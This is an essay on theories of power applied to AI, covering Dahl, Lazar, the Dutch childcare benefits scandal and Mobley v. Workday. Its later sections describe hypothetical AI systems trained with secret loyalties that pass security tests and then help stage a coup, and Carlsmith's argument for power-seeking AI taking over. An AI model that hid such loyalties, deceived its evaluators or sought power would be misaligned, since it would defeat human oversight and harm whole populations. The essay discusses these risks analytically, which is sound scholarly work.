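# Theories of power applied to AI systems

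## What power means and why AI researchers argue about it

In social and political theory, power is the ability of a person, group or institution to bring about outcomes, and especially to affect what other people do, have or believe. Scholars have argued for decades about how to define it more precisely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes their disagreements as deep and seemingly intractable. The argument spread to AI research when public offices, employers and online platforms began using software to make decisions about people. AI researchers who talk about power may mean very different things. One who calls a biased welfare algorithm a problem of power may mean that poor claimants have no say over the rules, while another who worries about advanced AI may mean that a small group could use it to take over a state.

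### Four distinctions

"Power to" is the ability to bring something about, whether or not this affects anyone else. "Power over" is a relation in which one party can get another to do, have or believe what it otherwise would not. Someone who learns to drive gains the power to cross the county on her own, and her driving examiner has power over her during the test. An AI image generator gives people who cannot draw the power to make a decent picture, while AI software that scans staff messages for rule-breaking gives an employer more power over the staff. Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt thought of power mainly as an ability, while the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl thought of it mainly as a relation between people. Some theorists treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", the ability to impose one's will. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy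 notes, think the two are separate concepts and that nobody should try to merge them.

Having power also differs from exercising it. Suppose a landlord could evict her tenant next month but never does. If power exists only when it is exercised, she has none over him so far. If it is a capacity, she has plenty, and he may keep quiet about the damp because of it. In 1974 the social theorist Steven Lukes defined power by its exercise, but by 2005 he was calling it "a potentiality, not an actuality". Similarly, an AI company may be able to cut off any customer from its model without ever having done so, and an auditor who looked only at its past actions would find no evidence of this power.

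Agential power is power held by an identifiable agent, such as a person, a firm, a state or possibly an AI system. Structural power is the patterned effect of institutions, norms and roles on people's prospects, with no single agent directing it. A landlord who rejects an applicant because he dislikes her accent exercises agential power. But if every landlord in town asks for three months of payslips, each for sensible reasons, a freelancer with a good income cannot rent a flat, and no one in particular is to blame. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, can work in a similar way. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces the injustices it finds in them to a culture of evaluation that developed over time and that collective practice sustains. But it also classes these injustices as avoidable, meaning that some agents have enough power to change the practice and have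 failed to do so. Both kinds of power can therefore be present in one case.

The meaning of "structural power" also varies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) follows the political economist Susan Strange, who used the term for the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act. The paper locates this capacity in control over cloud platforms, standards, finance and supply chains. A firm or a government can hold this capacity, so much of what Strange called structural would count as agential in the terms above.

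Finally, describing power is different from judging it. Parents have power over a six-year-old when they decide her bedtime, and hardly anyone thinks that unjust. Chatbots refuse some requests because their developers built them to. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that developers thereby use the model to govern its users, and a reader can accept that description while approving of every refusal. The word "legitimate" can blur the distinction because people use it both to describe power and to judge it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains, Weber called a regime legitimate when the people under it hold certain beliefs about its authority. Most philosophers use the word to mean that the power is in fact justified.

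### One risk score, two answers

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a city benefits agency buys software that gives each claimant a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. The supplier built it from the agency's records of past investigations. The agency's director has ruled that anyone who scores above 70 will be investigated and receive no money until the investigation ends. Caseworkers may override the score but almost never do. Claimants from one district score high more often than the rest, largely because earlier investigators spent more time there and so found more fraud.

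A lawyer and a sociologist agree on every line of the file. The lawyer says that the director has the power. She could raise the threshold to 90 this afternoon, and many claimants would have their money back; the caseworkers and the software only carry out her rule. The sociologist thinks the director has much less power. If she raises the threshold, the same district will still be at the top of the list, because the pattern comes from years of enforcement that nobody now in the building chose. He locates the power in that history and in the rules, budgets and habits that carry it forward.

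More facts would not settle this, because the lawyer and the sociologist define power differently. The lawyer defines it as what an agent can do to other people, while the sociologist includes whatever reliably shapes people's prospects, no matter who is in charge. A third colleague might point to the supplier, because somebody had to decide that "risk" would mean resemblance to people the agency had caught before. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) emphasizes that step, arguing that AI systems help define what a decision is about, so that need becomes a predicted cost and risk becomes a probability.

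This disagreement is partly about words, but it also leads to different remedies. The lawyer will want a right of appeal and a rule that the director must give reasons, while the sociologist will want the agency to rebuild its records or drop the score. The agency may not have the money to satisfy both.

### Lazar's working account

Lazar limits his account to "power over", the relation in which one agent has power over another. He thinks giving people more power to do harmless things is simply good, and that the question of who gets the new abilities belongs to theories of distributive justice, which cover how society's benefits and burdens are shared. He sets structures aside because other concepts can describe their effects on people's prospects, whereas no other concept describes this relation between agents. He still considers structures important, since they often determine who has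 power over whom. In his example, the legal system and the police in the United States put White people in a position of power over Black people. Whether a structure or an AI system can itself hold power is a separate dispute.

Within those limits, A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, B's options, or B's beliefs and desires. In Lazar's example, Alice wants Bob to hand over his firm's secrets. If she breaks his arm, she has made his life worse and so exercised power over him, whether or not she learns anything. If she threatens to break his arm, she changes his options, because he can no longer safely keep quiet. She also changes his options if she hacks his computer so that his emails reach her. If she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society at large, she affects his beliefs and desires. This counts as power even if the evidence is true and Bob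 is glad to know it, so the definition contains little moral judgement.

All of this has counterparts in AI. Governments use AI to help allocate housing, welfare and visas, which directly affects people's interests. A smart contract, a program that automatically enforces an agreement's penalties, can remove an option by disabling a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment. Search engines and recommender systems affect what people believe and want by selecting what they read.

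How much power A has depends on its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is the size and robustness of the effects on B. Deciding whether B lives or dies is at the high end, and choosing which advertisements she sees is near the low end. Lazar points out that automation can raise the degree without making the penalty harsher, because a certain penalty weighs more than an uncertain one. If a lender catches one missed payment in ten and charges 500 dollars for it, the expected cost of each missed payment is 50 dollars. If software catches every one, the expected cost rises to 500 dollars under the same contract.

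Scope is how much of B's life A can affect. An examination board can seriously harm a student, but only through her certificates, while an AI assistant that she uses to read, shop and write to her friends can affect much more of her life. Concentration is how many people A has power over. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts who will reoffend and has informed bail decisions in the United States. Previously, an individual could influence such decisions across several jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do so by choosing one understanding of fairness over another.

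Small effects on individuals can add up to a great deal of power over a population. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in a first-past-the-post system, and someone who can move each voter a fraction of a per cent towards his own politics. Lazar gives no figures, but suppose a million people vote independently, each equally likely to choose Blue or Green. Blue can expect 500,000 votes, typically give or take about 500 by chance. The owner of a platform then adjusts what people see, raising each voter's probability of choosing Blue from 50 to 50.1 per cent. About 999 in every 1,000 voters vote as they would have anyway, but Blue can now expect 501,000 votes. Because the extra 1,000 is twice the typical chance variation, Blue's chance of winning rises from about 50 to about 98 per cent. With more voters, a Blue win becomes even more likely, because the gain grows in proportion to the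 number of voters, while the chance variation grows only with its square root.

The result in that example depends heavily on voters being independent. Real voters swing together in response to events such as a scandal or a jump in prices. If these shared swings typically move Blue's share by two percentage points either way, the same nudge raises Blue's chance of winning only from 50 to about 52 per cent. That is well short of control, but it is still a remarkable influence for one company to have over a country.

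### From fairness to power

Many scholars of AI's social effects have urged their colleagues to ask less about whether a system is fair or beneficial and more about the power relations around it, partly because they are dissatisfied with the idea of fairness. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) argues that mathematical definitions of fairness are often mutually incompatible and tend to treat fairness in the abstract, while the people most harmed by algorithmic failures experience unfairness in their daily lives.

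Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe make a sharper objection, which *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises. An algorithm can treat people of equal "merit" equally, where merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's objective, and still reinforce existing inequalities. The benefits agency could adjust its score until equally "risky" claimants from every district had the same chance of being investigated. It would then meet one standard of fairness without changing its own idea of risk. Kasy and Abebe therefore also ask how the algorithm affects inequality and who gets to make the decisions. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) make a similar point about the data on which developers train their systems, and propose a power-aware perspective instead of a bias-oriented one.

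In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) give another reason to study power. They accept that finding bias in particular models is essential, but worry that researchers who do only that will miss the larger imbalances that build up as a few firms come to control the technology. An auditor can calculate a fairness measure from an agency's records, but no comparable procedure exists for measuring power. Kim and colleagues want to build an index of it, and so far they offer a conceptual framework and a plan for consulting experts about what to measure.

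Lazar supports the turn to power because he thinks it matters who exercises power and how, not only whether the results are good. He complains that writers on AI often assume that everyone means the same thing by "power" and that its moral importance is obvious. He points out that power is everywhere and is not necessarily bad. There is some evidence that power gets little discussion even where one would expect a lot. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) reviewed AI fairness papers on intersectionality, the way race, gender, class and other hierarchies combine. It found that 64% of the papers that cited the intersectionality literature engaged with power, compared with 25% of those that did not. A paper can engage with power without defining it, so the share that defined it is presumably lower.

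The complaint is partly out of date, because several papers from 2026 do define power, though in different ways. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) recasts power as informational asymmetry, which covers who collects information, who interprets it, and whom it makes visible. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, and counts AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) borrows Weber's distinction between getting one's way despite resistance and having one's commands obeyed. In the benefits agency, informational asymmetry suggests that the supplier holds power, because it knows how the score works, while obedience to commands suggests that the director does.

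Even careful authors shift between meanings of "power". In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar says that A has power over B if and only if A can exercise it, which makes power a capacity. Kim and colleagues, including Lazar, limit their index to "episodic" power, meaning power as it is exercised, and cite his work as a precedent.

One explanation for all this variety is that people who study different problems need different concepts. Lukes had a more radical one, that ways of thinking about power can themselves help to keep the powerful in place or help to unmask them. A technology firm looks a good deal less powerful to critics who count only its recorded decisions than to critics who also count what it could do. Whether a single definition could serve everyone remains open. The main conceptions on which writers on AI draw start from different questions:

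- Dahl's decisional power: who gets others to act differently from how they would have acted?
- The capacity definition in AI safety: how far could this agent achieve its goals, whatever they are?
- Lukes's three faces of power: what never comes up for decision, because someone has kept it off the agenda or shaped what people want?
- Weber's authority: whose commands will people obey, and what makes them believe they should?
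- Michel Foucault's diffuse power: how do classification and surveillance shape the people subject to them?
- Patricia Hill Collins's matrix of domination: how do race, class, gender and other hierarchies interlock across institutions?
- Republican non-domination, in Philip Pettit's version: who could interfere in people's lives unchecked, even if they never do?
- Design justice: does this system shift power towards the people who live with its results, or away from them?

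## Two test cases: a discriminatory algorithm and an AI-enabled seizure of power

Almost any conception of power looks convincing when the example is chosen to suit it, so comparing conceptions fairly requires using the same examples for all of them. In the first case, which is real, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. One of its tools was a risk model that gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a small group uses AI to take over a state, or AI systems take over by themselves.

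### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch government has helped working or studying parents pay for childcare. It covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and about a third for high-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the entitlement later, so a mistake can leave a family in debt. Poorer families can owe more because they receive more. If childcare costs €15,000 a year and the authority cancels the whole year's benefit, a low-income family owes up to €14,400 and a high-income family about €5,000.

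In 2013 the authority introduced what it called a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors from them. Each factor an application met added points to its risk score according to the factor's weight, so the more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Low-scoring applications went through automatically, while the highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who could not see what had raised the score. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it could change with experience without a programmer writing the change.

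One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. The government told Amnesty that using citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty seems right to have replied that a model which separates citizens from non-citizens distinguishes by nationality, even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike.

Officials also used nationality without relying on the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" and selected them by hand.

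According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the risk model would select a person of foreign descent were 8.39 times those for other recipients in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. If the model selected 1 in 100 of the other recipients, for example, an odds ratio of 8.39 would mean that it selected about 8 in 100 people of foreign descent. The ratio cannot show how much of the gap came from the citizenship question and how much from other differences between the groups, such as income.

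For a family that the model selected, events could unfold like this:

1. The authority suspended the family's benefit payments.
2. A civil servant reviewed the file and asked the parents for more evidence. When they asked what was wrong or missing, the authority often gave no answer.
3. The civil servant could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the authority to stop future benefits and reclaim everything it had paid.
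4. The authority demanded the money at once and in full, and the bill could easily reach tens of thousands of euros.
5. If a parent with the fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". That ruled out repayment in instalments.
6. Families fell into debt, and some parents lost their jobs, their homes or their marriages.

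The authority had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018, and the responsible politicians did not acknowledge its scale until years later.

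The data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented and blamed lawmakers, ministers and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

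Amnesty International concluded that using the model amounted to racial profiling, but did not attribute every harm in the scandal to it. Its *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls on all governments to stop using nationality and ethnicity data when they score people as possible criminals or fraudsters.

### How many families, and where compensation stands

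About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Nearly all of these applications, just over 69,000, had been assessed by February 2026, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The recovery agency paid at least €30,000 to each applicant it recognised as a victim. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that about 60% of them had received exactly that sum and the rest more, for an average of about €40,400. These payments totalled just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing that total by the average suggests that the agency recognised roughly 42,000 parents.

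That is not a count of the families the model selected, because the agency can recognise a parent as a victim whether or not a high risk score started the process. One of several grounds for recognition is that an official stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case.

Many parents also want compensation for further losses, such as a house they had to sell. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, reports over 20,000 such claims by 1 June and expects about 26,000 in total. The cabinet wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. It has moved parents out of the queue for the damages committee that used to advise on these claims, because clearing that queue would have taken at least another ten to twenty years. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court found that fining the state for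 late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

People also dispute who counts as a victim. The newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary, S.T.P.H. Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the surviving records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent answered it. Settling the matter would mean assessing every parent again, which she has refused to do because the state promised them certainty. So there will probably never be an exact count of the wronged families.

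### A private-sector counterpart: Mobley v. Workday

Private employers use software to sort people too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools. All of them turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

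Mobley sued Workday, the software's supplier, and not the employers, so the court first had to decide whether a supplier could be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, on the theory that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join if Workday's tools had screened them out since September 2020. That order was preliminary and left open whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

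The Dutch discrimination case is therefore better established than the Workday case. Dutch officials have admitted unequal treatment, and investigators have described how the citizenship factor worked. The Workday case has produced allegations, denials and a ruling about who can be sued.

### An AI-enabled coup

Anyone who stages a coup today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the ministries running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI could make this help unnecessary, even in established democracies, and they identify three risk factors.

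**AI loyal to individual leaders.** Governments and armed forces may replace many of their staff with AI systems. A head of state could then insist that these systems obey him personally rather than the law or the normal chain of command. If a president ordered the army to surround parliament, human soldiers might refuse or warn the press, but autonomous drones built to obey him would do neither.

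The people who build an AI system could secretly train it to be loyal to them. It would behave normally and pass its security tests until it had an opportunity to act on that loyalty. In the report's example, military robots pass such tests and carry out a coup after the armed forces have deployed them. If developers also use AI to build the next generation of AI, one hidden loyalty could spread to many later systems.

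**Exclusive access to top capabilities.** A few people in an AI company or a government could have sole use of systems far better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They could use these systems to build up power until they could stage a coup. If nobody else had comparable systems, they would not need anyone else's system to be secretly loyal to them.

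A president or general is best placed to demand that AI systems be personally loyal to them, while an executive or engineer at an AI company is best placed to build in a secret loyalty. Either could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best capabilities with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

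Rapid technological progress could make an AI-enabled seizure of power harder to prevent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do human research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Elections, courts and legislatures would still move at their usual pace. The paper treats takeover by the humans who control such AI as a different danger from takeover by the AI itself.

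### AI takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known step-by-step argument for AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

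The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each a rough probability, on the assumption that the premises before it are true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
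4. Some systems in use will in fact seek power in unintended ways, with a very large impact, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The exercise is mainly useful for locating disagreements, because someone who doubts the conclusion has to say which number is too high. If the other numbers stay the same, putting the third premise at 80% doubles the result to about 10%, and putting it at 4% lowers the result to about 0.5%. Critics have mostly disputed the claims in premises 3 and 4 that such systems would seek power.

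Carlsmith's scenario requires AI systems that seek power, but no person has to intend harm, and the developers might be trying hard to build something safe. The power-seeking distinguishes it from gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as economies and states stop depending on their work.

### How experts rate the risks

Neither an AI-enabled coup nor an AI takeover has happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. The most direct comparison with discrimination is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 24 risks conducted with 272 experts between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers, and may revise their own. The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about,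 and for each they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

Power centralisation was among the five most severe risks, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 11% if they take pragmatic precautions. Discrimination was outside the top five, although all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even with precautions. One participant saw discrimination as very likely to cause harm but limited in severity, giving biased AI in hiring, credit and healthcare a 70% chance of causing "substantial" harm, a 30% chance of "severe" harm and no chance of catastrophic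 harm.

The 18% covers more than coups. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, with unfairly shared benefits and more inequality as a result. A few companies getting very rich could fit that definition without anyone overthrowing a government. The nearest item to AI takeover was AI that acts against human goals, which the experts gave about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, or 9% with precautions. Those estimates would also include an AI failure that cost 100 billion dollars but left humans in charge.

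The scale is also awkward for comparing the two cases. An authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", one level below catastrophic, unless it becomes global or lasting. Financial losses between 100 million and 10 billion dollars also count as severe. The Dutch benefits scandal is therefore on the same level as such a takeover, if compensation is a fair measure of what the families lost.

Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that they tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. In a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. Neither group can easily show that the other is wrong,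 because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a base rate.

### Why the cases are hard to join

The Dutch scandal happened, so theorists can check claims about power in it against files, court rulings and what parents remember. A coup or an AI takeover is still only a possibility, so they have only scenarios and arguments to work with, and they can fill in the missing details to suit almost any view.

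The Dutch harm also came from many small decisions over several years. A developer included a citizenship factor, a manager set a €3,000 threshold, and a civil servant left a letter unanswered. Most would have looked like ordinary administration to the person making them. A coup, by contrast, is one large event that happens at an identifiable time, even if the preparations take years.

A culprit is hard to name in the Dutch case because the parliamentary committee blamed most of the state. In a coup, the culprit would obviously be the person who ended up in charge. In an AI takeover, it would be a set of AI systems, but people disagree about whether these can hold power or deserve blame.

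The two cases also have different victims. The Dutch authority's practices did the most harm to people with an immigrant background or a low income, while many other citizens never noticed them. A successful coup would take political power from nearly everyone at once, including people the old system had treated well. The Dutch state is slowly compensating the people it wronged, which it can do because its courts, newspapers and parliament still work, but someone who had seized the state could shut down all three.

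## Dahl: power as changing what others decide

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to "do something that ...". He drew this definition from the contrast between a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway, and a policeman who gets drivers to turn into a side street they would not otherwise have taken. Lazar treats this definition as the minimum meaning of "power over".

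### The formula

To turn the idea into a quantity, Dahl compared two probabilities. The first, p1, is the probability that B does x if A performs some act w. The second, p2, is the probability that B does x if A does not perform it. The amount of A's power is the difference, which he called M after the German word *Macht*:

M = p1 − p2

In his example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, whether or not Dahl politely suggests it, so the suggestion gives Dahl no power. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99%, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

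M can also be negative. Dahl imagined that whenever he asked his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, the boy went swimming, though he would otherwise have stayed in. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that a father who noticed this could ask for the opposite of what he wanted. The example shows that M does not depend on what A intends. Officials can therefore have power over people in this sense without intending to harm them, which matters for algorithmic discrimination.

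Dahl added that A must act before B responds, and that there must be some connection between them. Timing can change our view of who has power. In one of his examples, a company president announces policies and his top staff always comply. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had suggested every policy to him first. A minister who announced whatever an AI system had recommended the week before would raise the same doubt about who has power.

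A full description of power also needs its base, means and scope. The base is whatever A can draw on, such as an American president's right to veto bills. The means are how A uses the base, such as threatening a veto, and the scope is what others do in response, such as dropping a bill. Political scientists now usually use "domain" for the people A has power over, but in 1957 Dahl used it as another word for the base and counted the people separately as "respondents".

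### Ranking senators

Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank by power 34 United States senators who had served continuously from 1946 to 1954. They would have liked to know what each senator did before a vote to help or hinder a bill, but nobody had kept such records, so they used the votes. Roughly, a senator scored highly if the Senate was much more likely to pass a measure when he voted for it than when he voted against it.

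The rankings differed by subject, which a single list of powerful senators would not have shown. Senator George came first on tax and economic policy and was also in the top group on foreign policy. Senator Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but came near the bottom on taxes.

Dahl saw a serious flaw in the method, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would rank highest without having influenced anyone. The formula itself is not at fault, because it measures what the senator's efforts changed, but voting records cannot show that. Dahl thought the formula was still useful as a standard, because it showed researchers what was wrong with the measures they had to use in practice.

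### Who governed New Haven?

Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) asks who rules a city where nearly every adult can vote but wealth, education and access to officials are very unequal. Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, where the fifty largest property owners held nearly a third of the assessed property value in 1957. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had already concluded that a small group of business leaders dominated Atlanta. He based this partly on asking local leaders which ten people from a list of forty they would choose to decide on a project. Dahl objected that different people might lead on taxes, schools and new industry.

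Dahl therefore studied decisions in three areas in New Haven: party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education. *Democracy's Power Structure* (Wrong, 1962) describes the core of the research as an effort to identify everyone involved in these decisions from 1955 to 1959, using interviews and public records. Dahl then looked at who had successfully started or blocked proposals. The school decisions included an eye-testing programme and new procedures for promoting teachers.

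Dahl found that only a few people had much direct influence, and that they were mostly different people in each area. Mayor Richard Lee linked them by leading a coalition that he had to keep together. Ordinary voters had indirect influence, because elected leaders kept their likely reactions in mind. Dahl called the system pluralist, meaning that many sets of leaders each drew on different resources. One group might have money and another popularity, whereas before 1840 a small elite had held nearly all the resources. He did not claim that citizens had become political equals. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Stone, 2009) summarises the pluralist view as being that the danger in such a city was that nothing would get done, rather than that one group would dominate.

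The great strength of this approach is that other people can check its findings. Domhoff did so in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, using archives and the transcripts of Dahl's own interviews. A longstanding opponent of pluralism, Domhoff concludes that the business community and Yale University had backed urban renewal earlier and more strongly than anyone else. If he is right, Dahl gave the mayor too much credit, but Dahl's method of finding out who influenced whom is still sound. Domhoff also objects that the school decisions Dahl studied were too minor for business leaders to care about. This objection is harder to answer by checking the record because it concerns which decisions to study. It is close to the complaint that the powerful can keep an issue from coming up at all.

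The approach also discourages inferring power from wealth or reputation. Wrong thought that confusing potential with actual power was perhaps the most common basic error in the field, and remarked that one rich man may collect paintings while another collects politicians. An AI company's market value or stock of chips is likewise only a base of power. Someone who claims that the company has power over a government should be able to name something the government did, or would do, because of the company.

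### Whose 58 points?

Suppose a benefits agency investigates 60% of the claimants its software flags, but would investigate only 2% of the same people without the flag. These figures are invented. The flag raises the chance of an investigation by 58 percentage points, but Dahl confined power to relations among human actors, such as people, offices and governments, so the flag itself cannot have power in his sense. This raises the question of whose power it is.

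Answering this requires more detail about the example. Caseworkers pass two-thirds of flagged files to investigators, who take up 90% of those and none of the files that weren't passed on. The software flags 5% of all claimants, so the agency investigates 4.9% overall. If the agency dropped the software, it would choose the same number of people at random. It has a 90% chance of dropping the software if the minister orders it to, and a 5% chance otherwise. The vendor included a question about citizenship, which raises one non-citizen's chance of being flagged from 10% to 30%.

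| Actor | Choice | Chance of investigation after this choice | Chance after the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Pass on a flagged file instead of closing it | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Agency | Keep the software instead of choosing at random | 60% | 4.9% | 55 points |
| Minister | Stay silent instead of ordering the agency to drop the software | 57% | 10% | 47 points |
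| Vendor | Include the citizenship question instead of leaving it out | 19% | 8% | 12 points |

The top three rows concern a claimant whom the software has flagged, and the last concerns the non-citizen before the software has scored him. None of the four differences is 58 points, and they add up to more than 200, so they cannot be shares of a single quantity. The caseworker makes the biggest difference to one file. The vendor's effect is small but could recur in every agency that buys the product. The formula gives a clear result only after someone has chosen an actor, a respondent and an alternative. Lazar would look for whoever designs or deploys the system and keeps effective control of it, which points to both the vendor and the agency.

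The figures also describe power over officials, because officials open the investigations. By Dahl's definition, the agency has power over claimants only if it gets them to do something they would not otherwise do. If 70% of parents repay a disputed sum when the agency demands it, and none would otherwise, the agency's power over them in this respect is 0.7. Stopping a family's payments makes the family poorer but does not by itself get them to do anything, so it is not power by Dahl's definition, though Lazar would count it as power.

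An auditor would face a version of the chameleon problem. The auditor might find that the agency investigates 60% of flagged claimants and 2% of the others, but perhaps the flagged files are also missing papers, which staff would have noticed anyway. The agency could test this by hiding some flags from its staff at random. If staff still investigated 25% of the claimants whose flags they could not see, the flag would be raising the investigation rate for flagged claimants by 35 percentage points, not 58.

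### Applied to a coup

Dahl's definition best describes events like coups, in which someone gets his way against visible resistance. Suppose parliament has a 1% chance of dissolving itself this week, but a 90% chance if a general orders armed forces to surround the building. The general's power over parliament, in this respect, is the difference, 0.89.

The general first needs power over his own side. If his plan requires ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices would not be independent, but the plan would still depend on ten people. Drones built to obey the general would remove that dependence. Because drones are not people, Dahl would count them as part of the general's base, like his ammunition, rather than as respondents. The general would thus no longer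 need power over his commanders, and the drones would give him more power over others. Dahl's formula would fit an AI takeover equally well if AI systems could count as actors, but he restricts actors to human beings.

The definition is more useful for describing a coup than for warning of one. The New Haven method relies on decisions that people have already made, so an investigator could not trace who had prevailed until the general was already in office.

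### Comparing different kinds of power

Dahl could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who left cars near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that the two relationships were comparable. Power varies in its scope, the number of people it affects and how much it changes the probability that they will act in a certain way, and he knew of no valid way to combine these into one scale.

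This makes it hard to compare a tax authority with a coup leader. The authority might have a large effect on tens of thousands of parents in one part of their lives, while the coup leader might have a smaller effect on millions of people in many parts of theirs. Multiplying the numbers would give a total for each, but it would treat repaying a benefit and giving up a vote as amounts of the same thing.

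The narrowest rule Dahl considered still allows one kind of comparison. A's scope is greater than B's if A can obtain every response that B can and at least one more. A ruler who took over the state would control the tax authority along with everything else, so he would have more power than the authority's former director if he could get the same people to comply at least as reliably. The rule cannot be used to rank two actors whose powers merely overlap, such as a minister and a software vendor.

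Dahl replied that researchers must decide what is comparable based on what they want to find out, as they do when classifying plants or animals. That is reasonable for a study of senators voting on taxes, but it helps less in judging whether AI discrimination or an AI-enabled coup involves more power, because people also disagree about the purpose of that comparison.

### Compliance without an order

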